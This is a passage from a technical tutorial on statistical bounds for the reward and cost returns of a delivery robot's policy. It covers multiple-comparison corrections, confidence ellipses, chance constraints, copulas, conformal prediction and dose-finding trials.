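If we treat the three rows of the table above as three ensemble members, their rewards and costs have a correlation of almost exactly −1. Moving the cost column down by one row, with the last cost returning to the top, pairs the rewards 10.56, 10.00 and 9.55 with costs of 4.55, 3.33 and 4.00, and the correlation becomes +0.5. The average correlation over every possible shuffle is zero. Sorting each column separately from low to high, as a program might do when it computes percentiles, would give almost +1.

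Neither column's mean or spread changes, so the separate bounds stay the same, and checking them would not reveal the mistake. Training unrelated ensembles for reward and cost causes a similar problem, since no reward member is paired with any particular cost member.

Weather forecasters can lose the relationship between variables when they correct an ensemble of forecasts one variable at a time. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting, 2013) shows this for temperature and pressure in Berlin and Hamburg. In the 50 original forecasts, higher temperatures went with lower pressures. Correcting each variable separately removed its systematic errors, but samples drawn from the corrected forecasts no longer showed this relationship. Reordering each variable's samples to match the ranking of the original forecasts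 restored it, so the forecast with the highest temperature before the correction also had the highest temperature afterwards.

Restoring the order helps only if the members were related in the right way to begin with. *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022) notes that the method assumes this. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) describes a variant that adjusts the relationship using past forecast errors. Engineers who have already deployed several similar policies could make a comparable adjustment by checking each policy's predicted returns against long-run averages from real use.

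### How precise the estimate is

Suppose 30 paired episodes give a sample correlation of 0.5. Sample correlations have a skewed distribution, so the usual method first converts them to a scale on which the errors are roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + 0.5) / (1 − 0.5)) = 0.549.

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√27 = 0.192. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range for z from 0.172 to 0.927, and converting the endpoints back to correlations gives a 95% interval for ρ of about 0.17 to 0.73. The engineers can be fairly confident that ρ is positive but not that it is large. With 100 episodes and the same sample correlation, the interval would be 0.34 to 0.63.

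The formula assumes independent pairs that roughly follow a two-dimensional normal distribution. Rare, high-cost collisions violate this assumption, and resampling the pairs then gives a better interval. A thousand resamples of 30 episodes still contain only 30 episodes' worth of information, so n is not 1,000. For posterior draws, n is the number of draws, but the interval does not account for errors in the posterior itself. Five draws are far too few, since a sample correlation of 0.5 would give an interval from −0.68 to 0.96.

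If the sample correlation from 30 episodes were 0.2, the interval would run from −0.17 to 0.52. Although this interval includes zero, it would not justify setting ρ to zero. The engineers should use the value in the interval that is least favourable to the claim they want to make.

For a combined score with λ = 1, the worst case is the lowest ρ in the interval, because a lower ρ makes the score more uncertain. For the original robot, with a standard error of 1 for each return, the lower bound on the score is 3.92 at ρ = 0.2 but only 3.48 at ρ = −0.17. This is still well above 2.71, the bound the engineers would have to report if they knew nothing about ρ. However, the true ρ lies below the interval about 2.5% of the time, so a 95% bound is only guaranteed to hold about 92.5% of the time. Engineers who need the full 95% need to widen one or both intervals.

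If the engineers want separate bounds, they can set each at 97.5% and stop trying to measure ρ. If they need to know the sign of ρ, they should collect more episodes. At a sample correlation of 0.2, the interval excludes zero only with at least 97 pairs.

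## Computing separate bounds, joint boxes and joint ellipsoids

With the two estimates and their standard errors, engineers can compute bounds in several ways, some of which also need ρ. Most of the standard methods use the same two formulas,

R ≥ R̂ − cσ_R and C ≤ Ĉ + cσ_C,

where R̂ and Ĉ are the estimates, and they differ only in the multiplier c. For the delivery robot, with estimates of 10 and 4, standard errors of 1 and a cost limit of 6, the results are as follows.

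| Method | c | Reward at least | Cost at most | Joint coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected 95% bounds | 1.645 | 8.36 | 5.64 | At least 90% |
| Box calibrated to ρ = −0.8 | 1.846 | 8.15 | 5.85 | 95% if ρ is correct |
| Šidák | 1.955 | 8.05 | 5.95 | 95% at ρ = 0, never below 94.9% |
| Bonferroni | 1.960 | 8.04 | 5.96 | At least 95% |
| 95% ellipse projected onto each axis | 2.448 | 7.55 | 6.45 | At least 98.5% |

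The robot passes the cost limit with every method except the ellipse. So a joint method can be more conservative than separate bounds, even though it uses more information about the errors.

### Bonferroni and Šidák

The uncorrected multiplier suits a statement about cost alone. For k bounds that must all hold, the Bonferroni method divides the permitted error rate, α, by k:

c = Φ⁻¹(1 − α/k),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard errors on the normal curve. With α = 5% and k = 2, this gives 1.960. Dunn (1961), in *Multiple Comparisons Among Means*, published tables of the two-sided multipliers and remarked that somebody must have used so simple a method before, although Dunn could not find an example.

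The Šidák method starts from independent errors, for which each of the two bounds needs a confidence of only √0.95, or 97.47%. In general,

c = Φ⁻¹((1 − α)^(1/k)).

Šidák (1967), in *Rectangular Confidence Regions for the Means of Multivariate Normal Distributions*, proved that if the errors are normal, a box of two-sided intervals with 95% coverage under independence has at least 95% coverage under any correlation.

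This guarantee does not extend to a lower bound on reward paired with an upper bound on cost. Šidák quotes a one-sided result by the mathematician David Slepian in which coverage depends on the correlations themselves. For the robot, this means joint coverage falls as ρ rises. With the Šidák multiplier, joint coverage is above 95% when ρ is negative and slightly below 95% when ρ is positive, with a minimum of 94.94% at ρ = 1. The shortfall hardly matters, but the multiplier only lowers the cost bound from 5.96 to 5.95, so engineers can simply use Bonferroni.

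The standard errors matter more than the choice between these two methods. The multipliers in the table are correct only if the engineers know the standard errors. If they estimated the standard error of the cost from 25 shifts, they should replace the normal curve with Student's t distribution, which allows for the error in that estimate. The uncorrected multiplier then rises to 1.711 and the Bonferroni multiplier to 2.064. The cost bounds become 5.71 and 6.06, so the robot now fails the limit under Bonferroni. Šidák's 1967 proof covers unknown variances only if they are equal, which is unlikely for parcels and collisions. Šidák recommends Bonferroni for unequal variances.

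### Calibrating the box to the correlation

Engineers who know ρ can choose the smallest multiplier that gives the pair 95% coverage. Both bounds hold when

max((R̂ − R)/σ_R, (C − Ĉ)/σ_C) ≤ c,

and c should be the value that this maximum stays below 95% of the time. Statisticians call the result a max-t or sup-t interval. Engineers can find c by simulation:

1. Draw a large number of pairs of normal errors with standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ.
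2. Change the sign of the cost error in each pair and record the larger of the two numbers.
3. Take the 95th percentile of the recorded numbers.

Hothorn, Bretz and Westfall (2008), in *Simultaneous Inference in General Parametric Models*, describe the same calculation for many kinds of regression model, including one-sided versions, and provide software for it. Their method requires approximately normal estimates and a good estimate of their correlations. It treats the estimated correlations as the true ones, which they justify for large samples.

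At ρ = −0.8, c is 1.846 and the robot's cost bound is 5.85. At ρ = +0.8, c is 1.960, the same as Bonferroni to three decimals, because the two bounds almost never fail together. So with a lower bound on reward and an upper bound on cost, only a negative ρ helps, and even ρ = −0.8 lowers the cost bound by just 0.11. If the engineers use c = 1.846 and have misjudged ρ, both bounds still hold together at least 93.5% of the time, because each holds 96.8% of the time on its own.

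If the errors are clearly not normal, the engineers can calibrate the box directly from the resampled or posterior pairs of returns used to measure ρ. *Simultaneous Confidence Bands* (Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller, 2017) gives a procedure for two-sided intervals. In a one-sided version, the engineers cut off the same share of the pairs at the low end of reward and at the high end of cost. They start with 5% at each end and reduce the share until 95% of the pairs satisfy both bounds. The final share is always between 2.5% and 5%, and is about 3.2% at ρ = −0.8 with normal errors. If the pairs are posterior draws, both bounds hold with 95% posterior probability. With bootstrap resamples, the 95% coverage is approximate and depends on how well the resampling imitates fresh data collection.

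Calibration is more useful when there are many closely related quantities. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller estimated how an economy's output responds to a change in monetary policy at a series of later dates. Their calibrated intervals were about 35% narrower than the Bonferroni intervals. When they estimated one regression coefficient with different sets of control variables, the calibrated intervals were 15% narrower. Calibration may similarly help a robot that has separate cost estimates for neighbouring corridors.

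### The confidence ellipse

A box contains every combination of a plausible reward and a plausible cost, even those that fit the data badly as a pair. An ellipse leaves these out. Let u = (R̂ − R)/σ_R and v = (Ĉ − C)/σ_C be the two errors in units of their standard errors. If the errors are jointly normal and ρ is known, the true pair (R, C) satisfies

(u² − 2ρuv + v²)/(1 − ρ²) ≤ 5.991

The joint ellipse contains the true pair of values 95% of the time. It is defined by a measure of how far the pair lies from the estimates, taking the correlation into account. This measure follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose 95% point is 5.991. With more than two quantities, the same construction gives an ellipsoid and a larger threshold.

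If ρ is 0.9, the area of the robot's ellipse is π × 5.991 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 8.2. A two-sided Bonferroni box, which also limits how high the reward and how low the cost can be, has an area of 20.1. Calibrating that box to ρ = 0.9 reduces its area only to 17.8, because a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes cannot fit closely around a long, tilted shape. At ρ = 0, the ellipse has an area of 18.8 and loses most of its advantage.

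The smaller area is useful for questions about reward and cost together. Both Bonferroni bounds allow the pair that would worry the engineers most, a reward return of 8.04 with a cost return of 5.96. At ρ = 0.9, the left side of the formula is 76.8 for this pair, so it lies far outside the ellipse. The engineers can also use the ellipse to find that if the cost return is 6, the reward return would be between 11.2 and 12.4. An error that leaves out collisions also leaves out deliveries, so a robot more dangerous than estimated would also be more productive than estimated. At ρ = −0.9, the worrying pair is inside the ellipse, and the engineers cannot rule it out.

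None of this helps with the cost limit. The highest cost in the ellipse is 4 + √5.991 = 6.45, whatever ρ is. Used as an upper bound on cost alone, 6.45 holds about 99.3% of the time, so engineers who asked for 95% and rejected the robot because of this bound would be needlessly cautious. Part of the extra width arises because the ellipse is two-sided, so it also protects against errors in the favourable direction, such as a cost return much lower than the estimate, which the engineers don't need to guard against. A two-sided Bonferroni interval has the same problem and puts the highest cost at 6.24. The rest of the increase, from 6.24 to 6.45, comes from drawing a rectangle around the ellipse. The corners of the rectangle lie outside the ellipse, so the rectangle's coverage is higher than 95%.

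Statisticians have long known that the rectangle around the ellipse is "unnecessarily large", as Šidák put it. He observed that the rectangle is the same for every correlation. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller conclude that there seems to be no good reason to make a box this way.

The ellipse also depends heavily on ρ. If the engineers set ρ to 0.9 and the true value is 0.5, their ellipse is too thin and contains the true pair only about 68% of the time. A sample correlation from 30 episodes would rarely be that far off, but one from five posterior draws could be. The Bonferroni box keeps its 95% guarantee whatever the value of ρ.

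### Bounds on a combined score

The ellipse is more useful when the engineers care about a score such as R − λC. With λ = 1, the robot's estimated score is 6. Combining the two separate bounds subtracts 3.29 from this estimate, while a direct 95% bound on the score subtracts 1.645√(2 − 2ρ), which is less unless ρ is −1. But if the engineers assume independence when ρ is −0.8, the direct bound holds only about 89% of the time, as the earlier example showed.

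The direct bound also requires the engineers to fix λ before they see the estimates. If they instead try many weights and report the one that makes the policy look best relative to its uncertainty, they may choose a weight because the errors happen to favour it, just as they may choose a policy for that reason. In the worst case, they choose the weight for which the score is most overestimated. A nominal 95% bound then fails 11.5% of the time if the errors are independent and the weights are zero or more.

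The statistician Henry Scheffé solved this problem with the ellipse. Dividing the error in each weighted sum of reward and cost by that sum's standard error gives a ratio. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals*, a set of Johns Hopkins course notes, shows that the square of the largest ratio equals the left side of the ellipse formula. If the true pair is inside the ellipse, every weighted sum is within √5.991 = 2.448 standard errors of its estimate. The engineers can therefore choose λ after looking at the data, as long as they use 2.448 instead of 1.645.

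Dunn recommended listing the combinations in advance where possible and applying Bonferroni to the list. For one-sided bounds on the robot's score, a list of up to six weights gives a multiplier below 2.448.

Scheffé's multiplier also covers negative weights, which would reward collisions, and upper bounds on the score, neither of which the engineers need. For lower bounds that hold for all weights of zero or more, the smallest sufficient multiplier is about 2.19 at ρ = 0.8, 2.06 at ρ = 0 and 1.86 at ρ = −0.8. The table shows how much each method subtracts from the robot's score at λ = 1.

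| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.8 | Valid for a tuned weight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bound | 1.04 | 2.33 | 3.12 | No |
| Two uncorrected bounds | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 | Only with 90% confidence |
| Two Bonferroni bounds | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.92 | Yes, if λ ≥ 0 |
| Scheffé, any weight | 1.55 | 3.46 | 4.64 | Yes |
| Scheffé-type bound, λ ≥ 0 only | 1.39 | 2.91 | 3.52 | Yes, if λ ≥ 0 |

The Bonferroni bounds remain valid for a tuned weight because, whenever both are correct, they imply a lower bound on the score that holds for every λ ≥ 0 at once. They also give a tighter bound than the ordinary Scheffé bound when ρ is below about −0.28, but a Scheffé bound is much tighter when ρ is strongly positive. Suppose the engineers require a score of at least 4, and tuning λ on the same data gives λ = 1. At ρ = 0.8, the robot passes with a Scheffé bound of 4.45 but fails with a Bonferroni bound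 of 2.08.

### Many limits at once

A real robot may have a separate cost limit for each zone of the building. Testing every zone at the 5% level is still enough to decide whether to deploy, but upper bounds that must all hold at the same time need a correction for the number of zones. Suppose the estimated cost is 4 in every zone, with a standard error of 1.

| Number of bounds | Bonferroni multiplier | Upper bound for each zone | Multiplier from projecting an ellipsoid |
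|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96 | 5.96 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 6.58 | 4.28 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 7.29 | 11.15 |

The Bonferroni multiplier grows slowly because the tail of the normal curve falls off quickly. An ellipsoid in 100 dimensions has to allow for unusual combinations in all of them, so its projections become very wide. The ellipsoid's multiplier depends on the number of separate quantities rather than the number of statements about them, so it is still only 2.448 for a hundred scores that all combine the same reward and cost.

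Bonferroni bounds are also looser than necessary if the errors rise and fall together. For 100 cost estimates whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, calibration would lower the multiplier from 3.29 to about 2.37 and the upper bound for each zone from 7.29 to 6.37.

### Joint chance constraints

Limits can also apply to what happens on a single trip. Even if the engineers knew exactly how the robot behaves on average, a slippery floor or a sensor error could still push it into a wall. A chance constraint limits the probability of such an event. An individual chance constraint applies to one limit at one moment, while a joint chance constraint covers every limit throughout the trip:

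P(all limits hold at every step) ≥ 1 − Δ,

where Δ is the total failure probability that the engineers accept. Testing each limit at 5% is not enough here. A trip fails if the robot breaks any limit at any step, so the chances of failure accumulate.

Berkenkamp and colleagues faced the same choice when they tuned their quadrotor. Their large theoretical multiplier covers all the trials jointly, but they point out that a constant multiplier, such as the 2 they used for the linear controller, roughly limits the failure probability of each trial separately. A one-sided normal bound at 2 standard errors fails about 2.3% of the time, so the chance of at least one failure over the thirty trials could be as high as 68%. None of the thirty settings was unsafe, but the per-trial bound could not guarantee this.

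Ono and Williams (2008), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, study joint chance constraints for a controller that plans several steps ahead, assuming linear motion and normal disturbances. They use Boole's inequality, which also underlies the Bonferroni correction, to replace the joint constraint with individual ones. If the controller violates each limit i with probability at most δ_i, the joint constraint holds as long as the δ_i sum to at most Δ, the allowed probability of violating at least one limit. Each constraint then becomes a safety margin of Φ⁻¹(1 − δ_i) standard deviations between the planned path and the limit.

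### Dividing the error budget unequally

The shares δ_i need not be equal. Suppose the robot's position has a standard deviation of 5 cm at each of ten steps, and Δ is 5%. At nine steps the planned path stays 20 cm from the nearest wall, and at the other it passes a glass cabinet. Equal shares of 0.5% require a margin of 2.58 × 5 = 12.9 cm at every step. But 20 cm is 4 standard deviations, so the robot has only a 0.003% chance of touching the wall at each of the nine steps. Together they use less than 0.03%, which leaves 4.97% for the cabinet, where a margin of 8.2 cm is enough. The robot can then take a shorter path past the cabinet while the total risk stays at most 5%.

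The algorithm that Ono and Williams propose finds such a division automatically:

1. Give every limit an equal share of Δ and compute the best plan.
2. Find the limits whose safety margins do not restrict this plan, and reduce their shares towards the risk that the plan actually runs there.
3. Divide the freed risk equally among the limits whose margins do restrict the plan.
4. Compute a new plan and repeat until it stops improving.

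The plan never gets worse from one round to the next, because the freed risk was not affecting the old plan and giving it to the other limits only adds options. But the algorithm may stop before it reaches the best possible division of risk.

Ono and Williams tested their algorithm on 237 random problems in which a simulated system had to keep its position between two limits for ten steps, using as little control effort as possible. They allowed a 5% chance of failure. The table compares it with an older method based on an ellipsoid and with one that plans against a sample of random disturbances.

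| Method | Average control effort | Actual failure rate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative risk allocation | 0.091 | 3.8% | 0.33 s |
| Ellipsoid | 0.350 | Below 0.001% | 0.05 s |
| Random sample of disturbances | 0.096 | 2.8% | 212 s |

The ellipsoid method used nearly four times as much effort to prevent failures that the user was willing to accept. Sampling gave almost as good a plan as risk allocation, but it took over 600 times as long and does not guarantee the 5% limit with a finite sample. Risk allocation still left some of the budget unused, probably in part because Boole's inequality counts a trip twice if it breaks limits at two steps.

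The main drawback of unequal shares is extra computation. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) applies the idea to a controller that also shapes the spread of the system's possible positions. It explains that earlier work on this problem kept the shares constant because that made the whole task a standard type of optimisation problem. Choosing the shares as well requires a two-stage iterative algorithm.

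Engineers can divide the 5% between reward and cost in the same way, but they have to do it before they see the estimates. If the robot's estimated cost were 4.2, the Bonferroni bound would be 6.16, above the limit. If the engineers had assigned 4% to cost and 1% to reward from the start, the cost bound would be 5.95 and the robot would pass, but the reward bound would drop from 8.04 to 7.67. If they switch to this division only because the equal one failed, they can no longer claim 95% joint coverage. The cost bound could then fail up to 4% of the time and the reward bound up to 2.5%, so the guarantee falls to 93.5%. The path planner avoids this problem because it sets the shares from the known distribution of disturbances before any disturbance has happened.

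## Modelling joint failures with copulas and conformal prediction

The calibrated box and the ellipse both use ρ to describe the link between the reward and cost errors, which is enough if the errors are jointly normal. Otherwise, two pairs of errors can have the same ρ and the same separate bounds, yet differ greatly in how likely the robot is to be both slow and dangerous. A copula describes the whole link between the errors. Conformal prediction sets joint bounds directly from past prediction errors, without modelling the link.

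### Errors as percentiles

Let X be the amount by which the engineers overestimate the reward return, and Y the amount by which they underestimate the cost return. A large value of either is bad. The correlation between X and Y is −ρ. Let F(x) be the share of imagined repetitions of the data collection in which X is at most x, and G(y) the share in which Y is at most y.

Now replace each error with its percentile. If the reward errors are normal, an overestimate of 1.645 standard errors becomes 0.95. The cost errors may be very skewed, but the one that ranks above 95% of the others also becomes 0.95. If F and G are continuous, both percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and hold no information about the size or shape of either error. What remains is how the percentiles pair up. The copula is their joint distribution function:

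K(u, v) = P(F(X) ≤ u and G(Y) ≤ v).

The mathematician Abe Sklar introduced the term in 1959, along with the theorem that makes copulas useful. As Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau (2021), in *Copula-based conformal prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, explain, Sklar's theorem guarantees that every joint distribution has a copula for which

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = K(F(x), G(y)),

and that there is only one such copula if F and G are continuous. Engineers can therefore choose a normal distribution for the reward errors, a skewed one for the cost errors, and any copula to join them. Independent errors have the copula K(u, v) = uv.

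### The limits on joint failure

Both 95% bounds hold when neither percentile is above 0.95, so their joint coverage is K(0.95, 0.95). Every copula lies between the Fréchet-Hoeffding limits,

max(u + v − 1, 0) ≤ K(u, v) ≤ min(u, v),

which again put the joint coverage between 90% and 95%. The chance that both fail is

1 − 0.95 − 0.95 + K(0.95, 0.95) = K(0.95, 0.95) − 0.90,

so it lies between 0 and 5%.

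Joint coverage therefore exceeds 90% by exactly the probability of a double failure. This is why, in the delivery robot example, a negative ρ raised both quantities and a positive ρ lowered them.

The same limits restrict the correlation between two yes-or-no events. *Bayesian sequential monitoring strategies for trials of digestive cancer therapeutics* lists the possible range for several pairs of event rates. For example, if a drug works in 15% of patients and harms 30%, the correlation between the two events must lie between −0.27 and 0.64. For two bounds that each fail 5% of the time, the correlation between the failures can range from −0.05 to 1. At −0.05 the bounds never fail together, even though a correlation so close to zero looks like independence.

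### Same correlation, different tails

The copula of a pair of normal errors is called a Gaussian copula. Dividing both errors by the same random number and keeping only the percentiles gives a Student-t copula. The fewer degrees of freedom the copula has, the more this random number varies. Errors share a factor much like this when some rounds of data collection are noisier than others. For example, if engineers record their logs during a month of building work, both estimates become less reliable at once.

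The table compares a Gaussian copula with a Student-t copula with four degrees of freedom. In both cases the underlying normal errors have ρ = −0.8, and each bound fails exactly as often as its stated confidence allows.

| Each bound fails | Both fail, Gaussian copula | Both fail, Student-t copula |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 0.38% | 0.52% |
| 0.1% | 0.026% | 0.050% |

Under the Gaussian copula, if one bound fails, the other also fails 50% of the time in the first row, 38% in the second and 26% in the third. For any correlation below 1, this share falls towards zero as the bounds become stricter. Under the Student-t copula, the shares are 57%, 52% and 50%, and they level off at 49%. This limit, called tail dependence, is the value that the chance of one error being extreme, given that the other is, approaches as the threshold for "extreme" becomes stricter.

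Tail dependence can exist even when ρ is zero. With ρ = 0, the Student-t copula gives a 0.64% chance that two 95% bounds both fail, compared with 0.25% under independence. For two 99.9% bounds, double failure is about 80 times as likely as under independence.

The choice of copula hardly affects the joint coverage of two 95% bounds. At ρ = −0.8, joint coverage is 92.5% with one copula and 92.8% with the other. Engineers who only need both bounds to hold can use Bonferroni, which works with any copula. The tail matters if a double failure would be much worse than two separate ones, or if the bounds are very strict.

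The tail is hard to estimate. At ρ = 0, a thousand independent pairs of errors would contain about 2.5 double failures under the Gaussian copula and 6.4 under the Student-t copula, and chance could easily hide the difference. Choosing the wrong family of copulas can also make the estimates very inaccurate. *Developing prediction models to estimate the risk of two survival outcomes* tested several families on simulated patients who could suffer two events. With 5,000 patients, the Gumbel copula gave very poor estimates of the risk of both events unless the data came from a Gumbel copula. The Clayton and Frank copulas did well on five kinds of data but very poorly on data from a Gumbel copula.

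### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does without a copula family or a normal curve. Suppose the engineers have a model that predicts the total cost of each shift. They can turn its predictions into 95% upper bounds as follows:

1. Set aside n shifts that played no part in training the model.
2. For each of these shifts, compute a score, such as the actual cost minus the predicted cost.
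3. Sort the scores and take the one whose rank is 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add this score to the prediction for the next shift.

With 99 shifts, the engineers take the 95th smallest score. If the next shift is the same kind of shift as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The argument works for any model, although a poor model produces wide bounds. It needs at least 19 shifts, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of shifts and the bound is infinite.

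These bounds cover the outcome of one shift, not the cost return C. To bound C in the same way, the engineers would need at least 19 comparable earlier policies, each with a predicted return and a long-run average from real use, and few teams have deployed that many. The 95% is also an average over all kinds of shift, so the bounds might hold 99% of the time on quiet days and only 80% on crowded ones.

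### One threshold for both errors

Separate 95% conformal bounds do not guarantee 95% joint coverage either, and *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization* (2025) describes the usual Bonferroni correction as overly conservative. The alternative is to give each shift a single score, the larger of its two scaled errors:

max((predicted reward − actual reward)/s_R, (actual cost − predicted cost)/s_C),

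where s_R and s_C are typical sizes of the two errors. Suppose both are 5, and the 95th smallest of 99 scores is 1.9. If the model predicts a reward of 10 and a cost of 4 for the next shift, the joint statement is that the reward will be at least 10 − 1.9 × 5 = 0.5 and the cost at most 4 + 1.9 × 5 = 13.5. Both parts hold together at least 95% of the time. If bad errors in reward and cost tend to occur on the same shifts, the larger of the two is less often extreme, so the threshold falls without anyone having to estimate a correlation.

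Without the scales, the output with the larger errors determines the threshold, and the other output gets a needlessly wide bound. But if the engineers compute the scales from the same 99 shifts, the next shift is no longer treated like the others, and the ranking argument fails. Rousseau and Messoudi (2026), in *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, solve this by including the new case when they compute the scales. Its errors are still unknown, so their method considers the possible values. It produces either a region with a stepped edge or a slightly larger rectangle.

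Rousseau and Messoudi tested the method on 29 data sets with a 90% target. On the ten data sets with two outputs, the stepped region contained the true pair between 89.5% and 92.2% of the time, averaged over 20 random splits. A threshold on the larger unscaled error did about as well, at 89.9% to 91.5%. The regions differed mainly in size. The stepped region was the smallest of the seven methods' regions on 12 of the 29 data sets, but its advantage over the unscaled threshold grew with the number of outputs, so that advantage was weakest with two.

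On a data set with four outputs, one version of the method covered only 78.9% of cases. It failed because the model had predicted one output perfectly more than 80% of the time, so the typical error, and with it the scale, was zero. Measuring harm by counting a robot's collisions would cause the same problem if most shifts had none and the model correctly predicted that. Rousseau and Messoudi avoid the problem by setting the scale at a higher percentile of the errors.

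### Thresholds from a copula

Messoudi and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each output and use a copula to decide how strict the thresholds must be. Their most flexible version converts the errors on the held-out cases to percentiles, then finds the percentile u such that all the errors in a case fall below u in, say, 90% of cases. This copula is empirical because it is based on counting cases. They compare it with a Gumbel copula and with assuming independence, which gives u = √0.9, or 94.9%, for two outputs and a 90% target.

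They do not prove that the empirical version reaches its target, and it sometimes fell slightly short. In *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, Sun and Yu (2022) prove this for a version that uses one half of the held-out cases to determine the percentiles and the other half to determine u. If every output uses the same u, the second step is ordinary conformal prediction with the highest percentile in each case as its score, so the two joint methods are closely related.

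Sun and Yu predicted paths over many time steps and required the region to contain the whole path 90% of the time. The table gives each method's coverage, then the average size of its region.

| Task | Bonferroni | Copula, one step | Copula, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated particles, 25 time steps | 97.3%, size 1.97 | 86.9%, size 0.63 | 91.3%, size 1.08 |
| Simulated drone, 10 time steps | 91.6%, size 32.2 | 89.2%, size 16.9 | 90.0%, size 17.1 |
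| Real cars, 30 time steps | 98.8%, size 397 | 89.7%, size 107 | 90.2%, size 127 |

For the cars, the two-step method reached the target with a region 68% smaller than Bonferroni's. The one-step method of Messoudi and colleagues gave even smaller regions but missed the target on all three tasks. The proof for the two-step method requires each half of the data to be large enough. When Sun and Yu forecast Covid-19 cases with only 100 held-out series, one of their three runs missed the target.

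A robot with one reward and one cost has much less to gain from a copula, since its two errors overlap far less than those at 30 neighbouring points on a path. In the experiments of Messoudi and colleagues, only one data set had two outputs, and assuming independence gave the smallest boxes for it at the 90% level. Their median size was 19.7, compared with 29.0 for the empirical copula and 31.9 for the Gumbel copula, although the sizes varied a lot between test runs. The errors on that data set seem to have been nearly independent, which left little dependence for a copula to model. On a data set with four outputs and strongly linked errors, the empirical copula gave boxes about a fifth the size of those obtained by assuming independence.

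Assuming independence is also fairly safe for two outputs. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) correctly warns that thresholds based on independence can miss their joint target when the scores are dependent. With two bounds, however, the shortfall is negligible if each bound actually has the coverage that independence requires, as with the Šidák multiplier.

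### When the policy changes

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases, including the new case, is equally probable. Shifts by one fixed policy in an unchanging building nearly meet this assumption. A learning agent's shifts do not, because the agent changes its policy to behave differently. If the old policy avoided the east corridor and the new one goes through it, errors from the old shifts do not show how wrong the model is about the new ones. A joint threshold has no advantage here over two separate ones.

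In Sun and Yu's Covid-19 forecasts, coverage fell to 88.2%, below the 90% target, when they reused the copula from the first seven days of a forecast for the next seven. Re-estimating the copula for the second week brought coverage back to 90.1% but made the region about 18% larger. Coverage could drop much further for an agent that seeks out unfamiliar routes to improve its score, because the Covid-19 data involved no such optimization.

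The engineers can start again after each policy update and collect at least 19 new shifts before they compute a 95% bound. This works for an agent that changes its policy once a month, but not for one that changes it every few shifts. It also doesn't help them decide whether to deploy a new policy in the first place, because the agent hasn't worked any shifts under that policy yet.

### Evidence from dose-finding trials

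Cancer researchers have modelled benefit and harm together for decades. In a phase I–II trial, they look for a dose of a new drug that works often enough (efficacy) without too often causing serious side effects (toxicity). The dose corresponds to the robot's policy, efficacy to its reward and toxicity to its cost.

Thall and Cook (2004), in *Dose-Finding Based on Efficacy–Toxicity Trade-Offs*, designed one of the best-known methods. Their model has one curve for the probability of efficacy at each dose, π_E, another for the probability of toxicity, π_T, and a parameter ψ that links the two outcomes in the same patient:

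P(both) = π_E π_T + π_E(1 − π_E) π_T(1 − π_T) × (e^ψ − 1)/(e^ψ + 1).

When ψ is zero, the outcomes are independent. Whatever the value of ψ, the rule for accepting a dose tests efficacy and toxicity separately. In a trial of a drug for a complication of bone marrow transplants, a dose was acceptable if, given the data, there was more than a 10% chance that its efficacy rate was above 20% and more than a 10% chance that its toxicity rate was below 40%. Doses were thus acceptable until shown to be bad, whereas the robot's engineers have to show that a policy is safe. Among the acceptable doses, the method chose the one with the best trade-off between efficacy and toxicity.

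In one simulated version of this trial, the best dose worked in 80% of patients and harmed 22%, well within both limits. The method selected it 86.0% of the time when the outcomes were independent, but only 15.8% to 41.1% of the time when they were linked, even though the model included ψ. Thall and Cook explain that a link in either direction makes doses less likely to pass the two tests, and they consider this extra caution desirable. By the standard of the delivery robot, it looks unnecessary. The size of the effect is also puzzling, because the formula implies that the correlation between the two outcomes was no stronger than about 0.14 at any dose, so something else in the design may be the cause. MD Anderson, the cancer centre where Thall and Cook worked, later announced "very important improvements" to the prior and to the trade-off rule.

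In *Evaluating the performance of copula models in phase I-II clinical trials*, Cunanan and Koopmeiners (2014) tested whether a copula helps. They simulated trials with up to 45 patients and four doses, using Thall and Cook's rule to choose between doses. They generated the data from one of two copulas, then analysed it with the correct copula, with the wrong copula or by assuming independence. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination.

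Using the copula did not lead to better decisions overall than assuming independence. In the 20 settings with linked outcomes, the correct copula led to the right decision more often in 8 and less often in 12. The differences ranged from 4.0 percentage points in the copula's favour to 6.6 against it, with an average of 0.4 against. With 1,000 trials per model, chance alone can produce a gap of about 4 points, so it could explain most of these differences.

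One reason is that the link is hard to estimate from so few patients. With 44 patients and a true association of 0.8 in the Gumbel model, the average estimate was only about 0.2. That model, which has the same form as Thall and Cook's, also cannot represent a strong link between two yes-or-no outcomes. Even at an association of 0.8, their correlation is at most 0.2. The other copula allowed a much stronger link, with an odds ratio of 9, which was estimated fairly well, but the correct model still performed best in only four of ten settings. Cunanan and Koopmeiners suggest that choosing a dose may not require the correlation, although it matters for intervals and tests. Their results are therefore more relevant to choosing a policy than to the coverage of a pair of bounds.

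A copula can help when the link between outcomes is very strong and the data are plentiful. *Dose-Finding Based on Bivariate Efficacy-Toxicity Outcome Using Archimedean Copula* simulated trials of a drug to prevent blood clots, with 225 patients and an almost perfect link between benefit and bleeding. In one scenario, the copula found the correct dose in 66.4% of trials, compared with 59.3% for separate models. In another, the rates were 78.4% and 74.5%. In the third, both approaches always found the correct dose.

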